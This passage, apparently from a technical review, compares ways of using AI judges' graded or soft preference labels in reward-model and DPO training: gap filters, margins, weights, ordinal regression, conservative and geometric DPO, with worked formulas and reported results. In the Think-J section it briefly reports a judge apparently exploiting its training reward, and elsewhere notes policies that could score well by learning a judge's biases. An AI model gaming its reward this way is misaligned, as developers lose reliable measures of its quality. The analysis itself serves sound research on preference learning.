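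A dataset of ties alone is useless, because a reward model can fit it perfectly by giving every response the same score. But up to three quarters of the pairs could be ties without a clear loss of accuracy on RewardBench. A developer whose judge has already labelled close pairs therefore has little reason to discard the ties, provided that the tied responses really are close in quality. If a judge returns a tie because it can't check the arithmetic, the reward model would learn that right and wrong answers are equally good.

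### When the judge's probabilities are wrong

An AI judge's probability $q$ may differ from the true share $p$. The average squared error of an unbiased draw from the judge's belief then has two parts:

$$E\big[(Z-p)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Z).$$

A finer label reduces only the second part. It records the judge's belief more exactly, including its errors. Whether this is better than thresholding depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes.

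| Case | True share | Judge's probability | Error of soft label | Error of thresholded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, right side | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Underconfident, right side | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |
| Hesitant, wrong side | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Confident, wrong side | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Soft labels help most when the judge has low confidence on the pairs it gets wrong. They are worse than thresholded labels when the judge is underconfident on clear cases, and they make little difference when it is wrong with high confidence.

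Liu, Pan and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss knowledge distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. They split the effect into reduced variance and added bias, and they assume in their theorem about distillation that the teacher's errors cancel out over repeated training runs. A single judge that favours long messages violates that assumption because it makes the same error every time.

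Real judges' systematic errors can be as large as the noise that finer labels remove. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of getting a probability from two small judges, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To stand in for the public, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote ten times on each pair in randomly chosen roles, such as a safety advocate, an advocate of concision or an everyday user.

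| Method | Gemma, mean squared error | Qwen, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Share of 10 votes | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |

An error of 0.116 means the probability was typically off by about 0.34. Noise in the ten-vote targets can explain at most 0.025 of that 0.116. Tripling the number of votes should have removed two thirds of any error due to the judge's own sampling, but the total error fell by only 2% to 4%, so nearly all of it was bias. Newer judges may do better, although *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) still lists overconfidence and sensitivity to option order as known faults of judges' token probabilities.

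The last row of the table shows a simple partial remedy called temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by a constant fitted on pairs with known labels. If the constant is 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. This corrects general overconfidence without changing which response wins. It can't correct a preference for length, because it applies the same rule whichever response is longer.

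A developer with labelled pairs can also combine several judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found that calibrating a whole panel of judges gave better probabilities on four benchmarks than keeping only the most accurate ones. Even a judge that is usually wrong can be useful if its errors are consistent, because the developer can measure them and correct for them.

For verbal grades, the equivalent problem is choosing a number for each grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, call fixed conversions, such as a probability of 0.75 for "slightly better", arbitrary. A method that learned the spacing of the grades from data beat fixed probabilities in five of six comparisons on RewardBench.

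### Finer labels, repeated votes or new prompts

The theorem compares labels on the same number of pairs, but a developer with a fixed budget can also spend it on more pairs. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people prefer the warmer of two messages. The share varies between prompts with variance $v$, and the noise in a single vote has an average variance of $w$. With $n$ prompts and $m$ independent votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

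$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{w}{nm}.$$

Fixing the total number of votes $nm$ fixes the second term, and the first is smallest when each prompt gets only one vote. With an average share of 0.7 and $v = 0.04$, $w$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.04 = 0.17$. Ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts then give 2.7 times the variance of one vote on each of 50,000 prompts.

This ignores the cost of finding a prompt and sampling two responses. If producing a pair costs $g$ times as much as one vote, the best number of votes per pair is $\sqrt{gw/v}$. In this example, that is about two votes if a pair costs the same as one vote, and about four if it costs four times as much. Repeated votes are therefore more worthwhile when responses are expensive to generate, as in long reasoning tasks.

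Li, Li and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison while training their judges to predict the vote shares. They used one dataset of 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and another of 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The larger set produced better judges. Gemma matched the majority choice on 87.1% of test pairs, against 83.1% with the smaller set, and Qwen on 85.8%, against 82.6%. Their probabilities also had a lower mean squared error, at 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen.

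The researchers used reinforcement learning with the single votes and imitation with the vote shares. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the dataset, they also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the smaller set, and it still did worse than with 50,000 pairs. The number of pairs is therefore the more likely cause, though if both runs made one pass through their data, the larger set also gave the judge ten times as many training examples. The experiment trained judges rather than policies, and it tested only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether two or three votes per pair would have been better still.

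The theory of Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the assumed curve is right and training uses every vote, only the total number of votes matters, and the two datasets should be equally good. If the curve is wrong, extra votes on the same items soon stop helping. The worst use of the money is to collect ten votes per item and keep only the majority label, which is worth only about three votes in their model.

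All of this concerns votes from different people, real or simulated. Ten votes from one judge under one prompt only estimate that judge's own probability of preferring a response. If the developer can read this probability from the token probabilities, the finer label needs no extra runs, and every run can go to a new prompt. If the judge reasons first, the grade takes several runs that could have labelled new pairs instead.

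More pairs help only if they are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People labelled only a small part of the data, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but their labels accounted for most of the improvement. If a developer's judge has an unknown bias, buying a few thousand human labels may help more than getting finer grades or more pairs from the same judge, because the human labels can reveal the bias.

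## How graded labels are used in training, and what the experiments found

A developer can use a judge's grades to decide which pairs to train on, or build them into the loss. Each method assumes something different about what a grade means. In the table, $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. For DPO, $\Delta$ is the scaled difference between the two shifts. The grade appears as a score gap $g$, as a number $m$ that the developer assigns to each verbal grade, or as the probability $p$ that the chosen response is better.

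| Method | Loss for one pair | Assumed meaning of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gap filter | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ if $g \ge t$, otherwise none | Whether the binary label is trustworthy |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | Size of the difference |
| Weight | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | How much the pair should count |
| Ordinal regression | $-\log P(\text{grade, given } \Delta)$ | A range of sizes, with boundaries learned from data |
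| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Probability that the chosen response is better |
| Geometric DPO | $-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\Delta\big)$ | The same probability, used to shrink the gap |

### Dropping close pairs

A gap filter uses the grade only to remove pairs with small gaps. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied one to questions about European financial regulation. Two 70-billion-parameter models answered each question, and three judges from other model families scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and the scores differed by at least 1.5 points. They then deliberately made the rejected answers worse, for example by replacing a cited article with a wrong one from the same law, and trained on binary labels.

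Requiring three judges to agree protects against one judge's mistakes but not against mistakes they all make. In the final evaluation, the judges scored a model trained by imitation highest, although it did worst on a rule-based check of citations. It cited three times as many sources as the others, and most of the citations were unsupported. A filter based on such scores would keep pairs in which the chosen answer wins because of invented references.

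Meta used a similar filter on human grades for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on the pairs with the top two grades and discarded the rest.

Using binary labels after filtering for large score gaps has a theoretical justification. If a large gap means that the chosen response would win almost every time, then $p$ is close to 1 and the soft-label loss is almost the same as the binary one. Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats DPO on fresh samples, relies on this argument. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and pointed out that a large gap in a judge's scores is only a proxy for a probability close to 1.

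They also tested how large the minimum gap should be. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered new prompts, and GPT-4o scored these answers and one from a stronger model. The win rates below are against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Before these rounds, Llama's win rate was 31.7%.

| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average score of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
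| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

This is close to a null result. The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, and each comes from a single run made in 2024, so the differences could be due to chance. The experiment also had no unfiltered run. Still, 1,815 pairs with very large gaps worked about as well as 148,764 pairs. The close pairs may have added little, or a few thousand pairs may have been enough for the model to learn most of what it could from this data. A limit of 2,000 training steps per round may also have reduced the benefit of the larger sets.

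*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares training sets of 5,000 pairs each, so differences in quantity don't affect the results. The score gap is exactly 1 in the first set, exactly 2 in the second, and at least 3 in the third. On SysBench, a test of following system instructions, models trained on these sets satisfied 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of the constraints, respectively. Pairs with a gap of 1 gave the worst result on all six measures in the study. The paper attributes this to the judge's occasional errors, which are less likely to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are far apart. In practice, however, filtering by score gap leaves the developer with fewer pairs, and a comparison of equal-sized sets doesn't measure the effect of that loss.

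Best-against-worst selection can make the grade nearly useless even without a filter. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, the developers applied this selection to responses from models with very unequal abilities. In 97.9% of the resulting 245,898 pairs, the two responses scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The middle 90% of gaps ranged from 2.8 to 4.0, so weighting the loss by the gap would give the pairs with the largest gaps in that range only 1.4 times the influence of those with the smallest. Grades can affect training much more if the data still contains close pairs.

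### Margins and weights

Meta's Llama 2 reward models, from 2023, used the grade as a margin. Afsharrad and colleagues give one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

The loss pushes the reward gap $\Delta$ wider with strength $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where $m$ is the margin. When the two rewards are equal, this strength is 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.50 for the weakest. At a gap of 3, it is 0.50 for the strongest grade and 0.05 for the weakest. The margin therefore makes the model separate the rewards further when the preference is strong. It does not limit the gap when the preference is weak, because a margin of 0 leaves the ordinary binary loss, which never stops widening the gap.

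Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, reporting that its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

HelpSteer2, a 2024 project, used the grade as a weight instead, multiplying the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as putting three copies of a strongly graded pair into the dataset. When annotators agree, the weight only changes how fast the model learns from the pair, but when they disagree, it can change which response wins. Suppose 60% of annotators find the brief wedding message slightly better and 40% find the warm one significantly better. Without weights, the reward model learns a probability of 0.60 for the brief message. With weights of 1 and 3, it learns

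$$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3} = 0.33.$$

With these weights, training sums the strengths of people's preferences instead of counting their votes. A developer may want this if badly annoying a minority is worse than mildly disappointing a majority. But the learned probability no longer predicts what share of people would choose each message.

*Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning* (2026) compares margins and weights in DPO, for models that describe how people move their limbs. Adding a margin raised three models' scores on GPA, a captioning metric, by 1.16, 0.41 and 1.86 points over DPO without grades. Adding a weight raised them by 0.25, 0.27 and 1.08 points. Using both gave the highest score for every model, and Qwen3 gained 3.4 points on a baseline of 19.7. The grades in this study measure the severity of errors, which is probably easier to rate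 consistently for a limb movement than for the tone of a message.

TUR-DPO (Abas and colleagues) also combines a weight with a margin. The weight falls as the judge's uncertainty about a pair rises, but it has a set minimum because hard pairs tend to look uncertain and would otherwise have almost no effect on training. TUR-DPO beat plain DPO on all the tasks tested, but it also scores the structure of each response's reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to the grades alone. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses of score gaps, including Curri-DPO, which trains first on the pairs with the largest gaps, then on closer ones.

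Using score gaps made results worse in *Think-J* (2025), which trained AI judges by reinforcement learning. One version of the reward depended on the gap between the judge's two scores as well as on whether its verdict was right. This version lowered average accuracy in both reported settings, from 84.1% to 81.3% and from 85.3% to 82.0%. The paper attributes the drop to the judge exploiting the reward, and suggests that training data with absolute scores might prevent this. However, the printed formula rewards a correct verdict less as the gap widens. If that isn't a misprint, it could explain the drop without any exploitation.

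### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins and weights by intuition, without a model of how people grade. They propose ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible reward gaps into one band per grade and learns the boundaries from the data.

Suppose annotators choose between "about equal" and three strengths of preference for either response. Let $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ be the boundaries above which A is slightly better, better and significantly better, with matching negative boundaries for B. If $\Delta$ is now the reward of A minus that of B, the probability of the grade "A is slightly better" is

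$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_1)-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2).$$

With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and a gap of 1, the model predicts these grades (the boundaries are invented).

| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| Any grade favouring B | 18% |
| About equal | 20% |
| A is slightly better | 24% |
| A is better | 26% |
| A is significantly better | 12% |

For a pair that the annotator called "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between the two boundaries, and more than doubles by a gap of 4. Unlike a margin, ordinal regression therefore puts an upper limit on the gap for every grade except the strongest.

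Training could still lower the loss by scaling up all the rewards and boundaries together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already places every training pair in the right band, further scaling always lowers the loss. They prevent this by penalizing large boundaries.

Like Bradley-Terry, the model assumes that a single gap determines the whole spread of grades, so it can't separate preference strength from disagreement among people.

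Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose grades come from people. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for their best ordinal method, which uses the same boundaries for both responses, and for the three simpler methods.

| Training data and model | Ordinal | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.843 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 |
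| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 0.749 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

The ordinal method had the highest average across the six settings, at 0.785, followed by the weight at 0.768, the margin at 0.754 and the soft label at 0.738. But it beat all three simpler methods in only three settings. The weight scored highest on both datasets with Mistral, and the soft label scored highest on HelpSteer2 with Zephyr. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the ordinal method beat all three in four of the six settings. The ranking of the simpler methods changes so much between models that much of the variation probably comes from noise or from how well the researchers tuned each method.

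These results compare different ways of using grades, so they can't show whether using grades is better than ignoring them. A plain binary model appears only in a separate error analysis of Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where it made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282. These counts are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the ordinal model's 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench's 1,431 reasoning pairs would mean about 280 errors in that category alone. The error analysis probably used a different run or fewer pairs.

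In the same analysis, when the ordinal model scored the wrong response higher, it did so by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the binary model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model is wrong mainly on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence. But the two losses produce rewards on different scales. Training on binary labels keeps pushing reward gaps wider, while the boundary penalty keeps the ordinal model's gaps small. Dividing all of the binary model's rewards by eight would cut its average error to about 0.48 without changing any ranking. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical gap on the pairs it gets right.

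Predicting grades is more informative because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted boundaries to models already trained with the simpler methods. The best of these got 16.1% exactly right, and none came within one level more than 48.7% of the time. The gap between rewards therefore reflects preference strength noticeably better when the boundaries are learned along with the rewards. The 72.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because always guessing "about equal" would come within one level of every tie and every slight preference.

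Afsharrad and colleagues also trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Shifting grades by one level had little effect, even when they shifted every label. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. They explain that the learned boundaries absorb a systematic shift. This would help with an AI judge that labels responses "better" where people would choose "slightly better", but not with one that gives stronger grades to long responses, because that shift varies from pair to pair. The result also suggests that the model learns mostly from which response won and fairly little from the exact grade.

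### Soft labels, conservative DPO and geometric DPO

Putting a soft label into the DPO loss gives conservative DPO. Verbal grades must first be converted to probabilities, and one recipe from 2024 assigns 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $p$ is the label, so these labels correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These values are close to Llama 2's margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but conservative DPO shrinks a gap that exceeds its target value, while a margin loss keeps widening the gap even after it passes the margin.

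Geometric DPO, from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both. If $a$ and $b$ are the shifts of the chosen and rejected responses, the chosen side becomes $pa+(1-p)b$ and the rejected side becomes $(1-p)a+pb$. Subtracting gives

$$pa+(1-p)b-(1-p)a-pb = (2p-1)(a-b).$$

The method therefore multiplies DPO's log-ratio by $2p-1$, which is 1 for a certain label and 0 for a tie. One can also multiply the loss itself by $2p-1$, which Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) call confidence weighting in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

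The gradient shows how strongly each loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weights below are for a label of 0.75 and the same $\beta$ in every method.

| Method | Weight on the update | At the start ($\Delta=0$) | At $\Delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a binary label | $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | $p-\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.25 | −0.13 |
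| Geometric DPO | $(2p-1)\big(1-\sigma((2p-1)\Delta)\big)$ | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Confidence weighting | $(2p-1)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ | 0.25 | 0.06 |

All three graded methods start with a gradient half as large as DPO's. When the scaled log-ratio reaches 2, the policy's implied probability that the chosen response is better is 0.88, which is above the label of 0.75. Conservative DPO then makes the chosen response less probable relative to the rejected one until the log-ratio falls back to 1.10, where the implied probability matches the label. The other methods keep increasing the log-ratio, but more and more slowly.

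With $\beta$ at 0.1, conservative DPO stops when the two shifts differ by 11. By then, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 59,000. The change per token is much smaller because responses are long. If the whole change fell on the chosen response and was spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token would be about 6% more probable.

Geometric DPO shrinks the log-ratio for uncertain pairs, so the loss is computed as if the policy separated the two responses less than it does. Above a gap of 1.76, a pair labelled 0.75 therefore gets a stronger update than it would under DPO. In effect, geometric DPO uses a smaller $\beta$ for uncertain pairs, which lets the policy drift further from the reference model on them.

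The methods also treat ties differently. When the label is 0.5, conservative DPO pulls the gap back to 0 if training on other pairs has moved it, while geometric DPO and confidence weighting ignore the pair. Pulling the gap back to 0 makes sense if 0.5 means that people are evenly split or find the responses equally good. If 0.5 means that the judge couldn't check the arithmetic, ignoring the pair is better, because the policy may have learned from other pairs which answer is right.

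Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the judge's probability itself as uncertain. Their method allows the true value to lie anywhere in the range

$$p \pm \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

where the developer sets $\rho$, and trains on whichever value in the range gives the largest loss. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a label of 0.75 has a range from 0.61 to 0.89. Once the policy favours the chosen response, the loss uses 0.61, so the gap settles at 0.46 instead of 1.10. For labels between 0.35 and 0.65, the range includes 0.5, and the loss holds the gap at 0 as if the judge had called a tie. Binary labels have a range of zero width, so the method treats them as certain and reduces to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues report that it coped better than other versions of DPO with noisy preference labels.

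### One judge's labels in both forms

The best way to test whether grades help is to train on one judge's labels twice, once with the grades and once with the labels reduced to binary. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 while developing Constitutional AI. When their judge answered without written reasoning, soft labels from its token probabilities gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

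When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Without any limit on these probabilities, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results. They describe all these improvements as qualitative and give no figures.

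The result with reasoning isn't really evidence for graded labels. If nearly every probability is about 0.01 or 0.99, limiting the range turns nearly every label into 0.40 or 0.60. The labels still have only two common values and contain hardly any more information about how sure the judge was, but the target for the reward gap falls from about 4.6 to 0.41. A developer with only binary labels could do the same by replacing 1 with 0.60 and 0 with 0.40. Some of the benefit that people attribute to soft labels may therefore come from keeping reward gaps small.

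*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* made a more detailed comparison in 2024. The judge was Google's PaLM 2-L, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. The soft labels were the judge's token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the responses, and the binary labels came from applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the same probabilities. In the usual public datasets, most of the soft labels were between 0.95 and 1, so they differed little from binary labels. The researchers therefore built more closely matched pairs by pairing good existing responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also built pairs from Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday plans such as the steps for going to see a film.

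The table gives win rates against PaLM 2-L's own responses. On Plasma Plan, the policy scored 47.7% before preference training.

| Training pairs | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
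| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Geometric DPO beat binary DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Plasma Plan had 861 test prompts, so each win rate there is uncertain by about 1.3 points. A single difference of this size could be chance, but six in the same direction are more convincing. Conservative DPO used the same soft labels but did worse than binary DPO on five of the six datasets, and much worse where low-confidence labels were common. Whether graded labels improved results therefore depended largely on how the loss used them.

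The experiment also suggests that close pairs are useful for binary training. Removing every pair with a label of 0.8 or more cut the Plasma Plan training set from about 60,000 pairs to 30,000, yet binary DPO scored slightly higher when trained on the remaining close pairs than when trained on the full set.

PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, wrote one response in each pair, supplied the baseline responses and judged the results. A policy that learned PaLM 2-L's biases would score well even if people didn't prefer its answers. This affects all three methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the win rates. But a method that learns more from the judge's grades may also learn more of its biases, which would raise its win rate.

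Geometric DPO worked best on Plasma Plan with a $\beta$ of 0.3 and DPO with 0.1, so the comparison above at equal $\beta$ doesn't describe the best runs. Since $\beta$ also multiplies the update, geometric DPO at 0.3 starts with larger updates than DPO at 0.1 for labels above 0.67, and smaller ones for labels below it. At these settings, it works partly by giving confident pairs more weight without discarding the others.

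The paper attributes conservative DPO's poor results to the difference between predicting preferences and writing good responses. The researchers used the trained policies to predict which of two plans the judge would prefer. Binary DPO was right 94.0% of the time on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% and 66.3% of the time on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO predicted best on average but wrote the worst plans of the three. A simulation with 100 possible actions shows how this can happen. Conservative DPO matched the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action was a poor one that was common in the training data. This problem especially affects policies that always pick the most likely token, as these did in testing.

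This may explain why evidence for soft labels in reward modelling doesn't carry over directly to DPO. A reward model has to predict preferences, and soft labels help it do that. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses with high rewards. DPO has no separate search, so a loss that stops changing the policy once its preference probabilities match the labels may stop before the policy's most likely response has changed. A lower $\beta$ would let conservative DPO move the policy further from the reference model, and might close part of the gap.

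Afzali and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence, though their annotator was a small trained reward model, not a prompted judge. They trained reward models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, then used them to label the rest for training larger policies. They measured how often a separate reward model scored a policy's response higher after preference training than before it.

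Keeping only the annotator's most confident labels generally worked better than using all of its labels unchanged, and weighting every pair by $2p-1$ worked better still. Averaged over three datasets and two pairs of models, weighting scored 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping the most confident 30% and 67.5% for keeping the most confident 40%. Weighting by $p$ instead, which gives a pure guess half the influence of a label the annotator is certain of, scored 69.4% with the Qwen models, against 72.7% for $2p-1$. Each experiment was run only once.

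The paper's main comparison is less informative about grades, because the weighted and unweighted methods also trained their annotators differently. The unweighted method's annotator agreed with the human labels 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for the weighted method's. Even with this advantage, the weighted method did not improve every result. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the largest Qwen policy, with 14 billion parameters, scored 80.6% with weighting and 81.4% without.

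An annotator that is wrong on about a third of pairs is also the case in which confidence weights should help most. Suppose it is calibrated and gives half its labels a confidence of 0.55 and the other half 0.80. Then 67.5% of its labels are right, but after weighting by $2p-1$, the correct labels have

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.55 + 0.60 \times 0.80}{0.10+0.60} = 76\%$$

of the total influence. For a strong judge whose confidence is 0.90 on half the pairs and 0.99 on the other half, the same calculation raises the figure only from 94.5% to 95.0%. Strong judges can still be unsure about two similar samples from one policy. When GPT-5 had scored two responses equally and their true quality was close, it picked the better one only about 66% of the time. Weights could help considerably on such pairs, provided that the judge's confidence is lower on the ones it gets wrong.
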